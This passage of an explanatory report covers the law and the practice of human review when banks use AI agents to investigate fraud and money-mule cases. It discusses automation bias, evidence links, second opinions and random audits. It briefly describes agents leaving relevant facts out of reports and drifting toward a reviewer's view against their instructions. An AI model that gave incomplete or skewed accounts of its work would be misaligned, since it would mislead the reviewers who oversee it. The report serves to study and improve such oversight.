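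A customer's silence is harder to interpret, because the customer may be guilty or may never have seen the message. Patti Jo Cahoo said she never saw Michigan's questionnaire. In *DRN-6268296*, a Mr I didn't answer HSBC's questions, and the ombudsman counted this against him. A Mr T, the customer in *DRN-5972798*, didn't answer either and produced an invoice for a £13,156 payment only much later, but HSBC had to remove his marker because it couldn't produce the original fraud report.

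### The choir treasurer

Suppose Ruth, the analyst, gets a report on a customer called Helen. Fourteen people, most of whom had never paid her before, each sent her £180 one Thursday evening. Within an hour she sent £2,480 of the £2,520 to a new recipient. One sender's bank has reported the payment as fraud. The agent concludes that she is a "likely money mule".

Ruth reads the verdict and phones Helen. She asks whether Helen knows everyone who sent the money, and Helen says she doesn't, really. Ruth asks whether she kept any of it, and Helen says she kept £40. Both answers are true and fit the verdict, so Ruth confirms it.

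Now suppose Ruth looks only at the transactions before she calls, and starts by asking Helen to explain Thursday's payments. Helen says she is the treasurer of a choir and was collecting money for a trip. She says she has barely met some of the newer members, and that the £40 is a tip for the coach driver. She sends Ruth the coach company's invoice and group messages from the week before. Ruth confirms that the company received the money and asks the sender's bank to check its report. The bank replies that the sender's husband had seen an unfamiliar name on their joint account, and Ruth reverses the finding.

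The more easily a guilty customer could give an answer, the less it should change Ruth's mind. Suppose that 80 of every 100 customers with records like Helen's are mules. Almost all 100 would deny wrongdoing, so a denial reveals little. But if 18 of the 20 innocent customers and only eight of the 80 mules could produce convincing documents, a customer who produced them would have about a 31% chance of being a mule (8 of 26). Confirmation from the coach company would lower that chance further. If Ruth demanded the documents during a hurried call and only ten of the innocent customers could find them, the other ten would look guilty.

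Ruth should know something about the case before the call, because otherwise she might miss contradictions, as Mr H's adviser did. A sensible order is to read the transactions, ask an open question and write down the answer, then read the agent's report and ask about anything that doesn't fit. This order is a reasonable precaution, but it is unproven because the evidence on anchoring in the previous section comes from other kinds of work.

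### A person, a form or a voice agent

Automated questionnaires like Monzo's are much faster than people. A form can also ask every customer at the start what a payment is for, which HSBC's advisers didn't always do.

But a scammer can easily prepare for a form with fixed answers, especially if they can see the customer's screen. Mr L chose "goods and services" and got a warning about the wrong kind of scam. In *DRN-5367350*, Ms Z argued that fraudsters easily adapt to standard questions.

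A human interviewer can follow up an odd answer or notice the sound of typing, but the decisions above show that interviewers often don't, especially when they have a script to finish. Human interviews are therefore worth their cost mainly where staff have the time, the account history and the authority to go off the script. Monzo says its agent frees investigators for cases that need "judgement, empathy, and human conversation".

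A voice agent (software that talks to the customer) could combine some of these strengths by answering at once, asking follow-up questions and comparing each reply with the account's history. Commonwealth Bank already uses AI agents to waste scammers' time, and they have had more than 350,000 text and voice interactions. This suggests that software can keep a conversation going, but not that it can get the truth from a frightened customer. Someone ashamed of a romance scam might confide more easily in a machine, but other customers might be more willing to lie to one. A bank would need to test this on its own customers and give them a way to tell its voice agent from a criminal's.

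The bank could use a form or a voice agent to collect an explanation and documents from a customer accused of fraud, and give the customer a few days to find the documents. Before the bank closes the account or files a marker, a person who can change the outcome should consider the explanation and ask about anything unclear. Mr M had the chance to explain himself to Monzo, but the marker stayed until someone outside the bank took his explanation seriously.

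## Who answers in law for a wrong decision

Suppose Ruth confirms the agent's verdict on Helen, the choir treasurer, and the bank closes Helen's account. The same week, another customer, Daniel, reports that somebody has sent 900 (pounds, euros or dollars, depending on where he lives) from his account without his permission. The agent finds that the transfers came from Daniel's own phone with the correct passcode, concludes that he made them himself and recommends refusing a refund. Ruth approves this too. In fact, Daniel's flatmate had watched him enter the passcode and used the phone while he slept.

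In the EU, the UK and the US, both customers would normally claim against the bank, not against Ruth. The laws differ on whether her approval makes the decision a human one, what the bank must prove before it refuses Daniel, and how much it must tell Helen.

### When an approval counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities give cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, so the closure of Helen's account qualifies. Daniel's refusal probably does too, because it denies him money that payment law entitles him to. A declined card payment that he can retry probably doesn't.

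In practice the right works as a ban with three exceptions. A bank may automate such a decision if this is necessary for its contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which the law might authorise such decisions. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer reach a person, give their side and contest the decision.

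If Ruth's approval counts as a human decision, none of this applies. The guidelines say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement.

Ruth's approval rate of about 95% doesn't by itself show that she is rubber-stamping the agent's recommendations. The agent in the earlier example was wrong in only four of her 80 daily cases, so a perfect reviewer would also approve 95%. More than half of Ruth's few overrides are mistakes, but a regulator who looked only at her approval rate couldn't distinguish her from a reviewer who made no mistakes. The regulator would learn more from which records she opened, how long she spent on them, and whether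 her supervisor let her overrides stand.

A court might treat her two mistakes differently. It could well accept her decision on Helen's case as human, because she phoned Helen before confirming the verdict. She asked poor questions, but the law requires her involvement to be real, and poor involvement can still meet that requirement. On Daniel's case she read an extract for about five minutes and contacted nobody. If the agent had left relevant records out of that extract, the bank would struggle to show that she had considered all the relevant data.

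In the closest decided case, Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed what the software found. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was more than symbolic. A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did, not just a policy requiring review.

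### Scores that settle the outcome

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that heard her case noted that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

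The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges wanted to close a legal gap that would have let the credit agency deny having decided anything, while the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

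The ruling applies most directly to fraud scores from outside the bank. Suppose a company pools fraud data from many banks and sells them scores on their applicants, and three banks refuse Helen an account because of her score. The company may then have made an automated decision about her, although she has never dealt with it.

The case is less certain when the agent is the bank's own, because the agent and the analyst belong to the same organisation and the main question is still whether Ruth's review was real. But the Court's reasoning could count against any bank whose analysts follow nearly every recommendation. The Court didn't set a percentage at which a decision-maker draws "strongly" on a score. Agreement alone shouldn't be enough, since an analyst who studies the records first can reach the same answer without relying on the agent. The bank could prove this much more easily if the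 analyst had recorded a view before seeing the agent's verdict.

Customers also have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

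The customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually used. A log of the agent's queries and the evidence they returned would therefore be a safer basis for that explanation than the agent's own report, even though the report is already in plain language.

In two cases about credit rather than fraud, German data protection authorities fined companies for not giving applicants proper reasons for automated refusals. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over a refused credit card application, and Hamburg's fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar refusals.

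### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new provisions apply only to decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit.

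The bigger change is what happens if Ruth's review fails the test. In the EU, the bank then needs one of the three exceptions, while in Britain it can generally go ahead as long as it provides four safeguards. It has to tell the customer about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describing the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

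The law firm Wiggin points out that stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. These limits could matter more for an agent than for a conventional fraud score, because an agent that reads a year of Helen's payments may find bills from a clinic or donations to a church. If it uses them to decide her case, the bank may need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis to automate the decision.

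In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Wiggin notes that the draft defines a decision broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome", so the agent's finding that Helen is a mule could count as a decision even before the bank acts on it. According to a Chambers article on the ICO's approach to recruitment, human involvement has to be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

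The timing of human review therefore matters. If software freezes Helen's account at night and Ruth reviews the freeze the next morning, Ruth had no part in the original decision, but her review could still count as the human intervention that the law requires afterwards. If the bank automatically closes Helen's account and only asks an analyst to confirm the closure, it has neither involved a person in the decision nor given Helen a proper chance to respond.

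The rules give a bank that wants fewer obligations a reason to exaggerate how much its analysts do, because the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If the bank can describe Ruth's five minutes as meaningful human involvement, Helen loses all four safeguards. She can still complain to the bank and the ombudsman and ask for her data, although the bank may withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to hinder the prevention of crime. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

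The US has no general federal counterpart to these rules. California will require businesses to follow new rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Under those rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. However, the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal bank-privacy law, so the rules will probably not cover most of the information in Ruth's files.

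### The AI Act's exception for fraud

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of human oversight, but it probably doesn't apply to the agent Ruth reviews. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

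Ruth's bank would do badly against this standard if her supervisor returned her escalations or gave her too little time to check anything. But the Act's annex of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

An agent that investigates Daniel's transfers doesn't assess his creditworthiness, so it would fall outside this entry even without the exception. The exception matters more for software that checks loan applications for false identities. The hardest cases are systems that both detect fraud and assess creditworthiness. If the bank used the agent's finding about Helen to lower her credit score, for example, it would be difficult to argue that the system only detected fraud.

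Fraud systems are treated more lightly partly with reason, since they protect customers as well as banks, and a requirement to explain them in detail could help criminals. But these reasons are weaker for account closures, which can harm an innocent person at least as much as a refused loan. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk systems it lists. Someone refused a loan will be able to use this right, but Helen has to rely on the GDPR.

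Even the systems that the Act covers don't have to meet these duties yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, National Law Review reports. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says it also clarifies a grace period for older systems, which are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 may therefore have no duty under Article 26 for some years.

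### Who pays for a refused refund

Daniel's claim depends mainly on payment law, which protects customers much better against payments they didn't make than against scams.

| | Somebody else made the payment | A scammer persuaded the customer to pay |
|---|---|---|
| US | The bank must refund most or all of the loss, and has to prove authorisation if it refuses | No general federal right to a refund |
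| UK | The bank must normally refund by the end of the next business day | Banks must refund eligible transfers of up to £85,000 |
| EU | The bank must normally refund by the end of the next business day | No general right under the current directive |

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, set the rules for bank transfers and debit cards. The bank has ten business days to investigate Daniel's report. It can usually take up to 45 days if it first credits the disputed money to his account, and longer for some payments, such as debit card purchases in a shop. If he reported the theft within two business days of discovering it, he can lose at most $50. If the bank refuses a refund, it has to explain its findings in writing and, if he asks, give him copies of the documents it relied on. In court, the bank has to prove that he authorised the transfers.

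These rules concern the quality of the investigation and don't require a person to carry it out. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank may not look only at the payment instructions if other information in its own records could help resolve the claim. Suppose the account history shows that Daniel has never made a transfer at four in the morning, and that the recipient shares his address but not his name. If the agent ignored these facts or left them out of its report, Ruth's approval wouldn't make the investigation adequate.

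The penalty can exceed the refund. If the bank didn't credit Daniel's account within ten business days, and a court finds that it didn't investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for its conclusion, he is entitled to three times his actual losses, or $2,700 if he lost only the original $900. For credit cards, a separate law caps his liability at $50 and gives the issuer two billing cycles, up to 90 days, to resolve the dispute.

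The most relevant enforcement case involved an automated filter much simpler than an AI agent. In July 2022 two American regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined Bank of America a total of $225 million. The bank ran prepaid cards on which several states paid unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The bureau found that the bank had stopped investigating cardholders' fraud claims properly and instead relied on the filter to deny them. The filter also froze accounts based on a short list of warning signs, and many people lost access to their benefits for weeks or months.

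Helen and Daniel suffered the same two harms, a lost account and a denied claim. The filter wasn't a language model and did far less than an agent that examines a customer's history would, but the regulators objected to the lack of investigation, not to the type of software. If Bank of America had employed somebody to click "approve" on each result, the outcome would probably have been the same.

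A 2015 directive, PSD2, still governs payments in the EU. It requires Daniel's bank to refund him by the end of the next business day after he reports the transfers. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. British rules from 2017 are very similar.

The directive also limits what the bank can infer from its records. If a customer denies making a payment, a record that somebody used the phone and passcode is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised it. The agent relied on this evidence. The bank must also supply supporting evidence to show that Daniel was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A report that concludes the payment was authorised because the device and passcode were correct may be coherent but still not meet the legal requirements.

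Now suppose a scammer had persuaded Daniel to send the money himself. A British bank normally has five business days to refund him. It can pause this period while it gathers information, but has to decide within 35 business days. It may deduct up to £100 from the refund. It can refuse if he was complicit, or if he was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about the payment. The bank has to prove the negligence, and can't refuse on this ground if he was a vulnerable customer and this affected his ability to protect himself. An agent that treats every ignored warning as a reason to refuse would therefore misapply the law in some cases, even if it got all the facts right.

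The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the bank that holds a money mule's account a strong reason to find the mule. It may also lead the bank to close innocent customers' accounts too readily, since it shares the cost of a missed mule but owes customers like Helen no fixed sum for wrongly closing their accounts.

A customer in the EU has weaker protection against scams for now. The European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, under which banks would have to refund customers deceived by somebody posing as their bank. The rules won't apply until well over a year after they become law, so they don't cover a refusal in December 2026. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued three large banks and the operator of the Zelle payment network in December 2024 over their handling of fraud, but dropped the case three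 months later.

### Who answers for a closed account

Helen's position is weaker than Daniel's in all three places, because the law mostly regulates how a bank closes an account, not whether it was right to do so.

British banks must give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before ending the contract for an account opened on or after 28 April 2026. For older accounts, the minimum notice is generally two months. But a bank can skip the longer notice if it reasonably believes somebody is using the account in connection with serious crime. The agent's verdict could therefore remove the notice that would give Helen time to show the verdict is wrong.

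The EU also generally requires two months' notice. A separate directive gives people a right to a basic bank account, which a bank can close immediately if the customer "deliberately" used it for illegal purposes. Payment records that show money arriving and leaving within an hour don't prove that Helen acted deliberately, so a bank that relied only on them would take a legal risk.

American account contracts usually let the bank close an account at any time, and no federal law gives Helen a general right to keep hers. She has more protection if the bank reports her to an agency that other banks consult before they open accounts. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute the report with the agency, and the bank then has to investigate. As with Daniel's refund, the law requires a reasonable investigation, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out.

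In the EU and Britain, people can also claim compensation under data protection law for financial or emotional harm caused by a breach of that law, for example if the bank recorded inaccurate information about them. But Helen would have to prove the harm, which is harder than showing that 900 is missing, as Daniel can.

### Answering to supervisors

A customer's claim is about one decision, but financial supervisors have more reason to look at how the bank runs the whole process. In Britain, they can also take action against the executive responsible for that process.

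Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. There is no senior role specifically for AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the responsibility to fall on the chief operations officer at many firms, because that person normally oversees technology. A bank's head of financial crime could also be responsible for a fraud agent, so it would be wise to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

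The regulator could in principle discipline Ruth, because most bank staff must follow basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with skill, care and diligence. But it would have a much stronger case against an executive who knowingly gave her too much to check.

The regime isn't likely to change soon. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA left the regime as it is. As a result, the law firm expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover governance and accountability, the treatment of customers and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week (2026) that they do little to clarify what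 the regulator expects.

Rundle has a point, because "reasonable steps" is a vague standard for anyone deciding how many agent-written reports an analyst can check in a day. A fixed number would be clearer, but it would suit some banks badly and soon go out of date.

The FCA went further in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on what it expects from firms that develop or deploy AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the page reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes the regulator's main concern as agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, so the page wasn't written mainly for fraud teams. An agent that only recommends an outcome is less of a concern here, but becomes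 more of one if the bank lets its recommendations take effect without review.

In the US, a bank's duty to report suspicious activity to FinCEN starts at $5,000, so the $2,520 that Helen received wouldn't trigger it, although the bank could report her voluntarily. Federal law forbids the bank to tell her about either kind of report and protects it from being sued over one. If the report was wrong, Helen would have almost no way to find out or to claim compensation.

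The regulation places the duty to report on the bank and doesn't specify who must make the judgement. The manual for American bank examiners treats the decision to report as subjective. It tells examiners to focus on the bank's process and not to criticise individual failures to report unless they are significant or involve bad faith. Supervisors are therefore unlikely to blame Ruth for one wrong call. FinCEN's penalty against Michael LaFontaine, the former U.S. Bank executive, likewise concerned the design and staffing of a whole system.

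FinCEN and the banking agencies also clarified in October 2025 that banks don't have to document why they decided not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves work, but if an agent wrongly clears a customer and the analyst agrees, the bank may have no record that would let it discover the mistake later. A bank that wants to test its agent needs to keep more records than the law requires.

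In April 2026 three American supervisors (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks test and monitor their models with a looser version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new version because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also withdraws a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance.

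The guidance covers a statistical classifier that gives Daniel's transfers a fraud score, but not the hand-written rules that may have flagged them first, because it excludes simple rule-based software. It also doesn't cover the agent that reads the score and recommends refusing him. The agencies therefore offer the least specific advice on the part of the process that most influences Ruth's decision.

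The exclusion has limited effect, for two reasons. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general risk-management and governance expectations for banks. The new guidance is also not enforceable even for the models it covers, since the OCC states that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including agents, before taking further steps.

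In 2018 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published voluntary principles under which firms are accountable for AI models they buy as well as those they build, and should let customers appeal against decisions that affect them. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed guidelines that explicitly include generative AI and agents. Under these, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess how much harm each could do and match its controls, including human oversight, to the risk. An agent that helps to close accounts should be rated much riskier than one that summarises meetings.

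The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also changed its position during 2026. In its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it offered firms 12 practices, including human oversight suited to each system's risk and autonomy. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations.

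The final version in October put more emphasis on human oversight. It calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that determine when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank could require approval for every account closure and every refused refund above a certain amount, while letting the agent clear customers by itself.

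The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The warning seems right for fraud work. When a new colleague handles 50 cases well, a manager can reasonably expect similar judgement on the next one, but an agent with the same record may then treat an empty search as proof of innocence. The practices aren't binding, and the June draft states that following them doesn't release a firm from its duties under local law.

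### What a vendor contract can change

If Ruth's bank bought the agent from another company, it may want that company to pay for Daniel's refund. A contract between the two firms can require this, but it can't make Daniel pursue the vendor or relieve the bank of its duty to refund him. Vendors also usually cap what they will pay. If a faulty update led the bank to refuse 500 valid claims of £900 each, the refunds would come to £450,000. With a cap of £100,000, the bank would bear the other £350,000 as well as any fine.

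The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy outside technology services. British outsourcing rules do the same, as did American guidance from 2023 on banks' relationships with outside companies.

British regulators have already fined a bank executive over his oversight of a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that Sabis, a company in the same group, had built and would run. The move went badly wrong, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. In particular, he hadn't made sure that TSB got enough assurance that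 Sabis was ready. An executive who accepted a vendor's accuracy figures for a fraud agent without testing it on the bank's own cases could face similar criticism.

Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes customers' data solely on the bank's behalf must follow the bank's instructions and keep the data secure, but the bank remains responsible for the decision. If the vendor starts using the data for its own purposes, such as building a fraud score to sell to other banks, it becomes responsible for that use. When both firms are responsible for the same harm, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the firms then divide the amount between themselves.

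New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They are unlikely to help Helen or Daniel much, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money that a bank wrongly refused to return.

No regulator appears to have published an enforcement case over a language-model agent that investigated payment fraud. That may soon change in Britain. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect the regulator to act on failings in the use of AI that it has found at more than 200 financial companies. Until then, the Bank of America and TSB cases are the best guide to how a supervisor would treat such an agent. In both, the regulators held the bank responsible for a system it had chosen and failed to check.

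## How review could catch more errors, and how to measure it

A bank can defend its use of an agent much better if it can show that its analysts catch the agent's mistakes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, this requires detectable errors, reviewers able to spot them, and interventions that work. Most proposed remedies aim to make errors easier to detect or reviewers better at spotting them. No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on fraud analysts who review an agent's reports, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of doctors and members of the public.

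### Judging the case before seeing the verdict

If an analyst records their own view of the transactions before opening the agent's report, the agent's verdict can't influence that first view. The bank can later check how often the report changed the analyst's mind, and whether the change was an improvement.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises experiments with this and similar techniques, which make people stop and think before they accept advice. In one-off decisions, the techniques reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.

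Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better when only the final diagnosis and next steps were counted. The model by itself scored at least as well as either group did with it, so following its advice was usually sensible, and the trial provides little evidence about how to catch its mistakes.

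The model's analysis also seemed to drift towards the doctors' answers when they judged first and pasted those answers in, although its instructions were to analyse the case independently. A bank should therefore have the agent finish its report before showing it the analyst's view.

Judging first took the doctors an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance. The same delay on each of Ruth's 80 cases would take up 76 minutes of her seven-hour shift. The bank could limit the added time by requiring reviewers to judge first only on account closures, refused refunds and a random sample of other cases.

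### Making a report easier to check

People correct fewer mistakes when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people that found this for suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. One remedy is to link every claim in an agent's report to the record that supports it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of links to sources on 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave a wrong answer without explaining it, links cut the share of people who agreed from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the model explained its wrong answer, as an investigation agent's report would, the share fell only from 82.8% to 76.9%. 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

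Showing the record next to the claim may work better. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the page, for example under a dropdown button. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the source documents one click away in the same window. Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, but used them less when the AI also wrote an explanation.

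Links take little work to add because the agent's queries and their results are already on file. But a link can lead to a genuine record that doesn't support the claim. In the money-laundering system that Torres and colleagues tested on synthetic alerts, citations scored 0.98 for validity, but the evidence scored 0.88 for supporting the claims. Links also can't reveal omissions, because when the agent leaves out a fact, there is no sentence to link.

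A report can partly make up for this by presenting the evidence against its own verdict. The format that Torres and colleagues use has separate sections for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence. In the case of Daniel, whose flatmate used his phone, the contradicting evidence might be that he had never made a transfer at four in the morning, and the missing evidence might be who else knew his passcode, which nobody had asked.

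*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar formats with 12 people who checked an agent's answers to web research questions. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so this ranking is tentative.

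The researchers then built an interface around the list and tested it on 12 new people. Judgements were correct 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the agent's usual display, which isn't a meaningful difference. People found errors faster with the new interface, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong answer (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were part of the cause. A bank that adds a section called "evidence against" could have the same problem if analysts assume the agent was thorough because the section is there.

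Asking a question may work better than displaying a list. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question worked less well. Asking both may have been no better than asking one. A bank should therefore test such questions rather than choose the one its analysts like.

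Software can do some of this checking before the analyst sees the report. Torres and colleagues change one fact in a case and run it again to see whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. In the case of Helen, the choir treasurer, a bank could remove the other bank's fraud report from the file and rerun the case. If the agent still cited that report, its reasons would be unreliable. This check has been used only in tests on synthetic data, without analysts.

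### Getting a second opinion

Sharma's rule for escalating disagreements between an agent and a classifier is still a proposal. A bank could test it on new cases by comparing it with sending analysts the same number of randomly chosen cases.

The quality of these warnings can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. Presumably the second system was better at identifying its own errors.

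The bank could require two analysts to approve severe actions, such as closing an account. If each catches 40% of the agent's wrong closures and they work independently, both miss an error 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the catch rate rises from 40% to 64%. But if each also wrongly rejects 3% of justified closures, the share of justified closures that are blocked rises from 3% to about 6%. The added protection for innocent customers may justify that increase, particularly if the bank can limit payments from the account while a senior analyst settles the disagreement.

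The gain shrinks if both analysts read the same report, because an omission in it could mislead both. The second analyst should work from the records without seeing either earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. People may well be swayed in the same way. An independent investigation would take at least 30 minutes by the trade estimate used earlier, so the bank could do one for a few closures a day but not for every alert.

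### Smaller caseloads and random audits

Giving Ruth 40 cases a day instead of 80 would double her time on each to 10.5 minutes. The bank would then need twice as many analysts, unless it let software close more cases. The evidence that extra time reduces automation bias is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI.

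Extra time helps only if reviewers know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have revealed them. Similarly, an analyst could spend ten minutes confirming every amount in a report without checking whether the agent had searched the right account.

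Smaller caseloads don't help catch mistakes in cases that software closes without review. To find those mistakes, the bank has to fully investigate a random sample of these cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar audits for AI-written research and code. Companies would randomly sample the work and record its defects, when someone found each one, and whether a person had reviewed the work. This would show whether reviewers had missed a defect or never had the chance to see it.

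If a bank audits 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 30 minutes a case, the audit would take 150 hours. Automatic refusals should make up a larger share of the sample than they do of all cases, because customers' complaints reveal fewer of the mistakes in them.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Banks can easily count how often analysts agree with the agent, but they can learn almost nothing from that count about whether analysts are catching the agent's mistakes. In all three cases in the table, the analyst agrees with 98% of recommendations.

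| Agent's error rate | What the analyst does | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Corrects every error and reverses nothing else | 0 |
| 2% | Reverses 2% of recommendations at random | 39 |
| 10% | Corrects a fifth of the errors and reverses nothing else | 80 |

The second analyst reverses 20 recommendations, of which on average 19.6 were correct, nearly doubling the number of errors. Neither a target for agreement nor a minimum number of overrides would help, because analysts could meet the first by approving everything and the second by reversing correct recommendations.

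A checklist of training courses and written procedures gives only indirect evidence that human oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests testing oversight directly by having overseers monitor outputs for a period and measuring whether they detect faulty ones and correctly override them. The bank would need staff who know how to run such experiments.

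### Planting errors on purpose

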